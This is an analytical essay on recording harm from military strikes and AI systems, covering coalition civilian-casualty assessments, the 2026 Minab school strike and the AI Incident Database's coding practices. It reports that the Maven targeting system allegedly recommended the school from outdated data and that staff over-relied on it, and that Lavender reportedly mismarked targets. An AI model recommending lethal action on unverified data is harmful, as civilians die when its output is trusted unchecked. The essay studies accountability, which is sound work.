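In March 2017, Syrian forces allied with the United States were preparing to retake the town of Tabqa from ISIS. To weaken the defenders, the coalition bombed what it believed were two headquarters, a weapons factory and a police station. According to the first damage reports, the strikes went as planned. Claims of civilian deaths then prompted a single assessment of all four strikes, which Hathaway and Khan examined in detail.

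| Presumed target | Intelligence | Video | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First headquarters | One report, from October 2016, that an ISIS security chief often went there | One minute | Credible |
| Second headquarters | Did not support the claim that only ISIS used the building | Less than two minutes | Credible |
| Weapons factory | 10 and 28 months old; the building had been a bakery and food distribution centre | Two minutes, partly obscured by heat and smoke | Non-credible |
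| Police station | From September 2016 and January 2017; the building had been a fire station | None | Non-credible |

The assessors concluded that the strikes on the two headquarters had killed ten civilians, and they openly described the planners' mistakes. The planners had taken the first building off a list of restricted targets because they believed only ISIS used it, although their own file contained a warning that they had insufficient intelligence and no surveillance video. The coalition had also delayed the attack until it would most help the ground offensive, so the intelligence was older by the time of the strikes.

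The assessors found similar weaknesses in the intelligence on the other two buildings. People had posted detailed claims online of deaths at a bakery and a fire station, with photographs and videos of the victims. But the assessors relied mainly on the military's own video, which showed no casualties at the bakery, and there was no such video for the fire station. The coalition told the public that it had reviewed "available information and the strike video" and found insufficient evidence. Anyone who later studied only the credible cases for lessons about outdated intelligence would have missed half of the examples in this file.

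### Why nobody could study the causes

The Tabqa assessors described the causes in prose, and the forms had no checkboxes for factors such as outdated intelligence or brief surveillance. The forms did have a few fields for causes and lessons, but The Pulitzer Prizes page reports that most were blank or redacted. Anyone who wanted to know how often planners had relied on old intelligence would have had to read every file, including those with missing attachments and those that never fully reached a shared database.

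In 2018, Lewis tried to analyse the assessments together for a study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He told Khan that the final report left out almost all of his findings. The report instead relied mainly on interviews with assessment officers. They had noticed the secondary explosions and the people entering the target area, but few of the systematic reasons for most deaths. Their impressions probably had the same bias as the video they had watched. Margulies notes that the research organisation RAND later criticised the military for lacking the means to analyse and monitor "civilian-harm trends over time".

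A study of the files might have picked up mistakes like one from November 2016. A special operations unit watching a compound north of Raqqa mistook white bags there for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of explosives. It bombed a truck that had left the compound, saw what looked like secondary explosions and used them to get approval to bomb three buildings. The assessors later found no secondary explosions and no ammonium nitrate. They concluded that the compound was "more likely a cotton gin", which separates cotton fibre from seeds, and that two civilians had died.

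They recommended against a full investigation because they thought it would not produce new information or lessons. Hathaway and Khan see the strike as an example of confirmation bias, which the Air Force's inspector general blamed for the Kabul strike nearly five years later. The military had examples of this problem in its own records but no easy way to find them. Nobody can say whether studying those files would have prevented the Kabul strike.

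Full investigations could uncover causes that short assessments missed. In June 2015 the coalition bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, after planners estimated that no civilians would die. The blast killed as many as 70. Video of the strike could not have shown how planners reached their estimate, but targeting staff told investigators that they had spent hours reworking the plan until the estimate was low enough for approval, and that this was standard practice.

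A longer inquiry could also end in a convenient explanation. In March 2017 an American strike on two snipers in Mosul's al-Jadida neighbourhood set off explosives and killed more than 100 civilians in and around the building. This was the one case in which investigators visited the site. They found no wrongdoing and alleged that ISIS had planted the explosives and lured the coalition into attacking, which they called "CIVCAS [civilian casualty] entrapment". ISIS may well have done so, but the coalition had also failed to detect the civilians and the explosives, and the new term covers only the enemy's part.

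### The reforms of 2022 and 2023

In January 2022, soon after the publication of the files and the strike in Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. According to the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026), the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published that August, set out 11 objectives and 133 actions to be completed by the end of September 2025, and a formal instruction in December 2023 turned the policy into standing duties. Federal law requires such a policy to include ways to identify the causes of civilian casualties and for the public to submit claims. It also requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a central body of specialists.

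The most important change for recording causes was a new data platform, which the Pentagon expected to start using on 1 October 2025. It was to combine a standard method for handling data with a single repository of information about civilian harm. Staff could then have compared cases without first tracking down files from different commands. The platform would have made the kind of analysis Lewis attempted much easier, though bad strike logs and a lack of witnesses would still have been problems.

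The programme was behind schedule before it was cut. Commands had trouble hiring specialists, and the steering committee did not assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024. Still, by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four.

### What remains in 2026

That month the acting head of Pentagon policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. By April 2026 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, had announced no decision on them. Officials nevertheless stopped funding the data platform, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other work. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, writes that the administration ended the programme in 2025. In practice this is close to what DoD OIG found, but without a formal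 decision, officials have not stated a reason that outsiders could challenge.

The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with the policy that federal law requires. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* treats the findings as evidence of violations. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Representative Adam Smith telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now". According to The Intercept (2026), the Center's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The Pentagon's policy chief told the inspector general that reviews of the Center and the policy were under way, and did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

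The Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased annual report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one. Officials said the Center's remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, including the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In May 2026 CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation in a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions. He also said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran that harmed civilians.

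The Center has built a prototype AI assistant that helps military staff analyse data about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%. That could help planners who would otherwise have no time to look for civilians, though the figure measures speed, not accuracy. The assistant provides information for use during operations, so it does not replace the lost database of what went wrong in past strikes.

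The Pentagon still publishes an annual count of civilian deaths. It acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, excluding everyone who died in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in the spring 2025 Yemen campaign alone. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from mistaken reports and how much from deaths the military lacked the staff to assess.

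Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and the reaction to its removal may lead to a partial restoration, according to Rose and Allam (2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). In September 2026, however, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting on protecting civilians at NATO headquarters. The meeting was part of a multinational effort that the United States had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

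## The Minab school strike and its competing explanations

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American investigators concluded within two weeks that US forces were probably responsible, but by late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Most of what outsiders know comes from satellite images, videos and officials who spoke anonymously. Officials, reporters and lawyers have drawn at least six explanations from this material, ranging from an old database entry to a war crime, and each implies that different people were responsible.

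### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base as a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Later images show that a wall separated the school from the base from 2015, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The school had its own entrance by early 2016, and its outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017.

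AP (2026) describes the school as one of more than 30 with the same name that Iran set up for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, and others came from the surrounding city. Neither the school's location nor its pupils' family ties made it a lawful target.

The US military keeps potential targets in a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and each location has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of CENTCOM, which ran the campaign, was probably responsible for the school's entry. Investigators would have to establish which one it was before they could explain why the entry was out of date.

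A US official told AP that an analyst identified the building as a school about seven years ago, which fits the date of 2019 given in a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Agencies did not share this widely enough for the people who developed targets to know about it. It is less clear what they thought the building was. One of The Washington Post's sources said that the military had identified it as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. CNN's Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military believed the site was a Guard naval base.

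The databases also contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to Cohen, senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

The analyst's note concerned this particular building, but the people choosing targets apparently never saw it, which is evidence of a failure to share information. Commanders reportedly did know of the database warnings about old intelligence in general, so those warnings are evidence of a decision to proceed despite them.

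### The missiles and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was struck at about 10:45. But Abdollah Karyanipak, a father, told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the attack began.

The number of missiles is also uncertain. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the compound. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found that two cruise missiles hit the school itself, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AP saw damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not verify how many munitions struck the school.

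The public evidence against the United States is strong but partly indirect. A video that The New York Times (2026) verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, not the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. ProPublica reports that President Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran". By then, the US military's first reviews had indicated that its forces were responsible.

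| Who gives the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, at the end of the first day | At least 108 bodies | – |
| Iranian state media, as quoted in early March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by AP | 168 | Most |
| Airwars | 157 identified by name; 168 at most | 123 identified by name |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

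Airwars spent months identifying victims from open sources, because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war. The adults on its list include 26 school staff and five parents who had each lost at least one child. The UN mission's figures are identical, so the two counts may not be independent.

Iran's government used 168 as a slogan, and the national football team arrived at the World Cup with the number on their jackets. Cohen cites state media for a death toll of 168 children and 14 adults, which is hard to reconcile with Airwars' list unless 168 was originally the total. US senators were still using a figure of 175 in July, which is also above Airwars' upper estimate.

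### What is known about Maven's part

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines information from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications into one picture of a battlefield. In the Iran campaign, it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to attack it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. During planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The US version runs partly on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

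Early reports played down AI's role in the Minab strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Semafor went further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reporting that initial speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong". A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades. The official said "I would be surprised" if the site wasn't already on a list.

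In October, Bloomberg attributed a larger role in the strike to Maven. According to EconoTimes' summary of the Bloomberg report, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and that Maven had recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes.

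These accounts are compatible. The building may have been in the database for years before Maven drew on the entry and recommended an attack. In that case, the software did not create the false belief about the building, but its recommendation helped lead to a strike on the first day of the war.

Palantir declined to comment in March. It has since said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company may be right if "at fault" means that Maven malfunctioned, because a system that recommends a site listed as military in its data could be meeting its specification. But a targeting system is meant to find military targets, and by that standard the recommendation was an error.

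In March, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said of the military's use of AI that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Under the usual procedure, legal advisers review each target and an officer, typically a three-star commander, approves it. Investigators can use this procedure to look for the person responsible, but it doesn't rule out over-reliance on AI, because someone who accepts a recommendation without checking it has still made the final decision.

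It remains unclear who approved the strike, how long anyone spent examining the target, and whether Maven showed its users the databases' warnings about old intelligence. It is also unclear what part, if any, Claude played. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

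### Six explanations

| Explanation | Who advances it | Who would have to answer | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry | Whoever maintained the database entry | Newer intelligence and better databases |
| Targeting mistake | Officials quoted in March | The people who developed, checked and approved the target | Stricter checks before approval |
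| Over-reliance on AI | People involved in the internal review, according to Bloomberg | Commanders who let staff rely on Maven, and perhaps Palantir | Independent checks on its recommendations |
| Staff cuts | Former Pentagon officials | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Restoring the civilian harm specialists |
| A series of preventable failures | A US official quoted by CNN, and some legal scholars | The Pentagon as an institution | Reform of the whole targeting process |
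| Unlawful attack | Human rights groups and the UN mission | The United States, and possibly individual commanders | Reparation and prosecution |

Outdated data is the best supported of these explanations. Several news organisations reported it, and satellite images confirm that the building had changed. But it doesn't explain why the data was out of date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working with CENTCOM. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the agency's move to a newer database had been delayed. Managers decide how many analysts to hire and when to replace a database, so even this technical explanation involves management decisions.

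Calling the strike a targeting mistake shifts attention to the people responsible for checking the school's entry on the target list. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that the school had been on "lists of verified targets", which suggests that someone was supposed to have verified it. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the campaign. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, an average of more than 450 a day.

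Over-reliance on AI is harder to establish. It would explain why staff didn't question the entry, and Maven's speed would have left them less time to do so. But planners using the same database without Maven might also have chosen the school. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need to know how often analysts rejected Maven's recommendations and how often they rejected old targets before they started using Maven.

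The argument about staff cuts has a similar difficulty. Bloomberg reported that civilian harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence partly to the cuts. Wes Bryant, who had led harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts had stopped its work updating the no-strike lists. But he also said it was well known while he worked there that the lists were out of date. The wrong entry had survived for years before Hegseth took office, including while the Center was growing, so the cuts can't explain how the error began. They may well have removed a chance to catch it, though.

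The legal scholar Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with the strikes in Kunduz and Kabul, which the United States called a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake". Her comparison is useful because both of those strikes went wrong without Maven. A combination of several failures fits the evidence better than any single failure.

The weakness of this explanation is the problem of many hands, since an inquiry that spreads the causes over a decade and several agencies may find nobody responsible. The explanation's breadth can also give officials a convenient reason for delay. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

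### More AI as the remedy

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

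This remedy follows from attributing the strike to outdated data. It might have worked in Minab, where the play area had been visible on Google Earth for about nine years. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that some targeting experts favour a similar approach, in which software would compare targets with services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person.

The changes address the other diagnoses less convincingly. Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a mistake it flags will stay there until a person corrects it. An analyst spotted the school in 2019, but the correction did not reach the people choosing targets. Before the strike, commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was old, and they could do the same with warnings from Maven. A flag gives much more protection if someone has to resolve it before a strike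 can go ahead. The stronger refresh procedures may require this, but their value depends on whether commanders can waive them when rushed.

Someone also has to examine the flags. In a campaign with thousands of targets, a sensitive check would probably produce many false alarms, and none of the reported changes brings back the civilian harm specialists. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told The Washington Post that anyone who thinks AI will magically remove the confusion of war "is lying to you", and that the "biggest challenge" was supplying current and accurate data.

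### An inquiry without a published report

After a strike, the military reviews what it hit and with what effect in a battle damage assessment, which has up to three stages. For the Minab strike, the first two stages took less than a week and indicated that US forces had struck the school. The New Arab reports that a source told CNN officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

On 11 March The New York Times disclosed the preliminary finding of US responsibility. According to Michigan Public (2026), the military then opened a formal investigation in which investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike. Officials had described the strike as human error, but the inquiry extended beyond whoever fired the missiles.

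A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted the findings in April. CENTCOM then kept them under review. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts would normally examine all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources also said that CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews so that only a handful of officers could read them, even though commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them.

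A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. That is reasonable, because the DIA may have been responsible for the outdated entry and would then have been reviewing its own work. But it does not explain why so few officers could see the interviews. Cohen's sources suspected another motive for not involving the DIA. The previous year, the agency's assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim of success, and its director later lost his job.

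The administration has not publicly accepted responsibility or settled on another explanation. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. By contrast, the Pentagon admitted its mistake less than a month after the 2021 Kabul strike.

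About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the full report in July, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, told AP that Congress had not received enough information. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Two days later, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterms. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

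CENTCOM has changed its targeting system without publicly explaining what went wrong. Its staff may have learned from the strike, but Congress can't judge whether the changes address the causes the investigators found.

### Whether a mistake settles the legal question

Politicians who defend the military have mostly argued about intent. Hegseth said in March that "we never target civilians". Senator John Kennedy called the strike a mistake and contrasted it with deliberate attacks by Russia. According to an analysis in Lawfare, however, a mistake in choosing the target "does not excuse responsibility", because the United States may have broken international humanitarian law if it failed to take precautions such as keeping its no-strike lists up to date. An honest belief that a target was lawful can clear an individual of a crime, but the state may still be responsible.

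Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026), published four days before the preliminary finding became public, called the attack unlawful. It asked the United States and Israel to assess their responsibility and prosecute anyone who had committed a war crime. Amnesty International (2026) argued that the strike would amount to "recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack" if the attackers had failed in their duties to protect civilians.

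The UN mission went further in September, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike, on Lamerd. A criminal conviction would require a higher standard of proof. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's conclusion that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missiles did not go astray, and the deaths were not a side effect of an attack on the base. But the finding is still consistent with a mistake about what the building was, because the attackers could have aimed at it without knowing it was a school.

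Reports differ on which crime the mission meant. AP quotes a statement about "indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes quotes the crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The first description seems to fit Lamerd better, where missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, although Amnesty also used it for Minab. The difference matters to the defence because someone accused of attacking a civilian object can argue that they honestly took it for a military one.

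The White House rejected the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, citing the US withdrawal from the Human Rights Council. In AP's account, neither reply addressed the evidence about how the school became a target.

The database warnings are probably the most important evidence on recklessness. Commanders who never saw the analyst's note did not know that this building was a school. But if they bypassed warnings that their intelligence was severely out of date, they may have known there was a substantial risk that some of their targets were no longer military. A defence lawyer could answer that old entries are often still correct, and that a general warning about thousands of sites is weak evidence about any one of them.

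The defence would have more trouble showing that the risk was justified. The crew at Kunduz had to identify a building during a battle, whereas the school was a fixed site in an attack the United States had planned. Satellite images could have shown the wall, the entrance and the play area. A prosecutor would still have to show which commanders saw the warnings, what the warnings said and whether there was time to recheck the target.

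The legal debate was still going on in November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considered whether the strike had violated international humanitarian law. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) addressed American accountability.

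## How AI incident databases define and code harm

Few AI harms get an official investigation, so researchers comparing cases rely on public databases, which curators build mostly from news reports. Three databases are widely used. Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), where human editors decide which ones describe an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from the public.

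Mengesha, Owen and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that the AIID held 1,460 incidents in 2026 and the OECD monitor held 9,218. The OECD monitor processes only four days of news at a time, so later coverage of an event can appear as a new incident. Its larger total therefore doesn't mean that the OECD has found six times as much harm.

### What each word lets in

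*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of AI leads to harm "directly or indirectly", and it separately classifies events that could plausibly lead to an incident as hazards. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The event must be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes or could cause harm.

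The Minab strike is a useful test of these terms because people dispute AI's role in it. Bloomberg's sources say Maven recommended the school as a target, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

The AIID's definition covers "alleged" harm, so its editors can include the strike based on Bloomberg's sources without waiting for the Pentagon to confirm their account. The OECD's definition omits "alleged" and requires that AI actually contributed to the harm. The difference is smaller in practice because the OECD monitor also relies on news reports.

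"Implicated" is harder to apply. The AIID's editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Maven was implicated if its recommendation put the school on the first day's list, when children were in class, but not if planners working from the same outdated entry would have struck the school that morning anyway. Editors can't determine this from news reports, so their answer depends on which account they believe.

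The OECD's definition covers "use" as well as "malfunction", so Palantir's denial does not affect whether the strike fits it. A definition limited to "malfunction" would probably exclude the strike, since Maven may have worked to its specification. The word "indirectly" also extends the OECD's definition to a recommendation that an officer then approved.

The remaining terms matter when nobody gets hurt. The table applies them to three imagined versions of the case.

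| Imagined event | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst notices the playground and cancels the strike | Incident, as near harm | Hazard | Unclear, since a quiet cancellation is hardly a crisis |
| Maven flags the outdated entry and planners cancel the strike | Usually not an incident, because a built-in safeguard worked | Possibly a hazard | Unclear, for the same reason |
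| The wrong entry stays in Maven's data, but nobody plans a strike | Issue | Hazard | Not an incident, because nothing sudden has happened |

The AIID uses the term "issue" for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category to deal with a backlog of reports that didn't qualify as incidents. One concerned a Chinese "AI prosecutor" that could reportedly press charges with 97% accuracy. The curators didn't classify it as an incident because "the inevitable harm event has not happened yet". So even when an error rate makes wrongful charges almost certain, the AIID doesn't count an incident until someone reports a case.

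### Why the AIID doesn't assign fault

The AIID's editors work from public sources and can't investigate incidents, so Atherton and McGregor describe their records as documented allegations, not verdicts. They write that "implicated" doesn't mean that the system was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. Developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users may share responsibility.

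The curators of the AI Incident Database also began without settled definitions. According to the database's criteria page, aviation has clear definitions, but in computing people still argue about what counts as AI and which harms it causes. The curators therefore add to their rules as hard cases come up. McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most decisions depended on whether someone *alleged* that an event met the criteria, and that they wanted to provide a forum for resolving such questions.

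The guide tells editors to write "allegedly" about a pending lawsuit, but to state a violation directly once a court or regulator has found one. Accidents, negligence and deliberate misuse all qualify as incidents, so an editor can record a death without first deciding which of these caused it. If a database accepted only malfunctions or only violations, editors would have to establish the cause before they could record the death.

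Other people's labels can still affect a database that uses neutral wording, though. Before an editor can record an AI harm, someone has to recognise AI's part in it, a stage that Mengesha and colleagues call attribution. An editor who accepted officials' early description of the Minab strike as human error would have had no AI incident to record until Bloomberg reported on Maven seven months later.

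### Coding the Tempe crash

Once an event is in the AIID, coders can classify it under several taxonomies. The taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) records who was harmed and what kind of harm they suffered. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records technical causes: what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong. Coders mark each GMF label as "known" or "potential", so they can record an informed guess without presenting it as a finding.

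The table sorts facts about Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe under the two taxonomies.

| Fact | CSET | GMF |
|---|---|---|
| Herzberg died | Harmed entity; tangible harm to physical health that has occurred | Outside its scope |
| Uber's software was driving | The AI system involved | Goal (automated driving) and method (such as object classification) |
| The software kept relabelling her and discarding her history | The link between the system and the harm | Failure cause |
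| Uber paused emergency braking to limit false alarms | The link between the system and the harm | Perhaps a failure cause, but no field for Uber's reason |
| Uber cut the crew from two operators to one and seldom reviewed its recordings of them | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and Arizona required little of it | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

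An editor could mention the last two facts in the incident's description, which usually runs to about 500 characters. But then nobody could easily count how often understaffing or weak oversight contributed to a harm. The Pentagon's civilian harm assessments had the same problem.

Databases could include other fields, such as the four levels of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System used by aviation investigators: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. In the Tempe crash, Uber's neglect of its recordings would fit under supervision, and its lack of a safety division under organisational influences. In a 2022 study, Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in the crash, including structural, organisational and cultural ones.

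Macrae could do this because official investigators had published detailed reports, which most incidents don't get. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes GMF as suited to short, incomplete or noisy reports. Fields for management decisions would therefore often stay empty, but even an empty field would be useful because it would show what nobody had looked into.

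Under CSET's rules, as Krawczyk and colleagues summarise them, an event counts as AI harm only if there is a "direct link" to the AI system's behaviour. A strict coder might therefore exclude Minab, since an officer had to approve the target.

An early set of CSET codings on the AI Incident Database's website included a field for intent. Coders marked 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and four as "deliberate or expected". Grouping "expected" with "deliberate" makes sense for harms that an operator foresaw and accepted, such as a known rate of false positives. But news reports may not contain the evidence coders need of what the operator knew, so some of the 72 may also have been expected. Another field was for the "party responsible", which meant whoever had operational control of the system, not whoever was to blame.

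Krawczyk and colleagues found that most AIID records lack taxonomy codes, although basic fields such as the date and the alleged deployer are nearly always filled in. Sidhu and colleagues add that no taxonomy covers the whole database. MIT's AI Incident Tracker now uses a language model to rate the severity of the AIID's incidents and suggest possible causes. The model works from the same submitted reports, so it can't supply facts that reporters never learned.

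### What the counts can show

A rising number of incidents can mean that AI has become more harmful, that more people use it or that journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately to tell the first two apart. For example, reported US crashes involving automated driving systems rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance these vehicles drove rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate fell from about nine crashes per million miles to about five and a half. The crash figures came from a regulator that requires companies to report crashes, and few other uses of AI have such a source.

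Comparisons also depend on whether coders agree. Mengesha and colleagues tested this on two topics, injuries or damage from autonomous vehicles and harm from chatbots. Three people judged whether each vehicle record matched a precisely worded question, and four people did the same for the chatbot records. Agreement between people, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), averaged 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots, which is only moderate to good for a fairly simple task. A language model agreed with the people slightly more than they agreed with one another, but the researchers call the test a sanity check because there were so few raters.

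These coders did not code causes, which would probably be harder. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies that coders had applied to them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) relays an example from the database's editors of two crashes involving the same autonomous vehicle, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. Coders could agree perfectly that both were collisions caused by conditions unlike the training data, and still fail to record the difference that an engineer needs to know.

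### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues judge that an incident is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously related to AI, and has a vocal, English-speaking victim. Harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is among the least likely to be recorded, and journalists may never report it.

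Military cases are also subject to secrecy. None of the definitions excludes them, but the AIID's guide has conventions for ten recurring types of incident, including deepfakes, fraud and automated driving, and none covers military targeting. Krawczyk and colleagues do not list defence among the most affected sectors in CSET's data.

Incidents involving systems that select many targets are also hard to count. Under the AIID's guide, a statistical pattern without identifiable events is an issue rather than an incident. The finding that Lavender reportedly marked 10% of its targets wrongly would therefore be an issue on its own, while a strike on one wrongly marked man would be an incident. Editors can also record a whole campaign as a single incident, so an entry about Lavender could cover one death or thousands and would add one to the total either way. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count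 repeated failures among the field's open problems.

### Who responded after an incident

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that news-based records contain too little detail to teach developers much about technical failures, so they used the AIID to study how people react to incidents. They analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and their 4,743 reports. They then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one response.

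The editors had meant the tag for official statements by developers and deployers, but only five of the 163 tagged reports qualified. Those five promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would change. Many of the others recorded reactions from victims and lawmakers, or companies' comments to journalists or regulators. In these comments, companies often blamed a customer or supplier. After a sepsis prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor it to their own practice.

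| Who was known | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation that was both developer and deployer | 45% | 33% |
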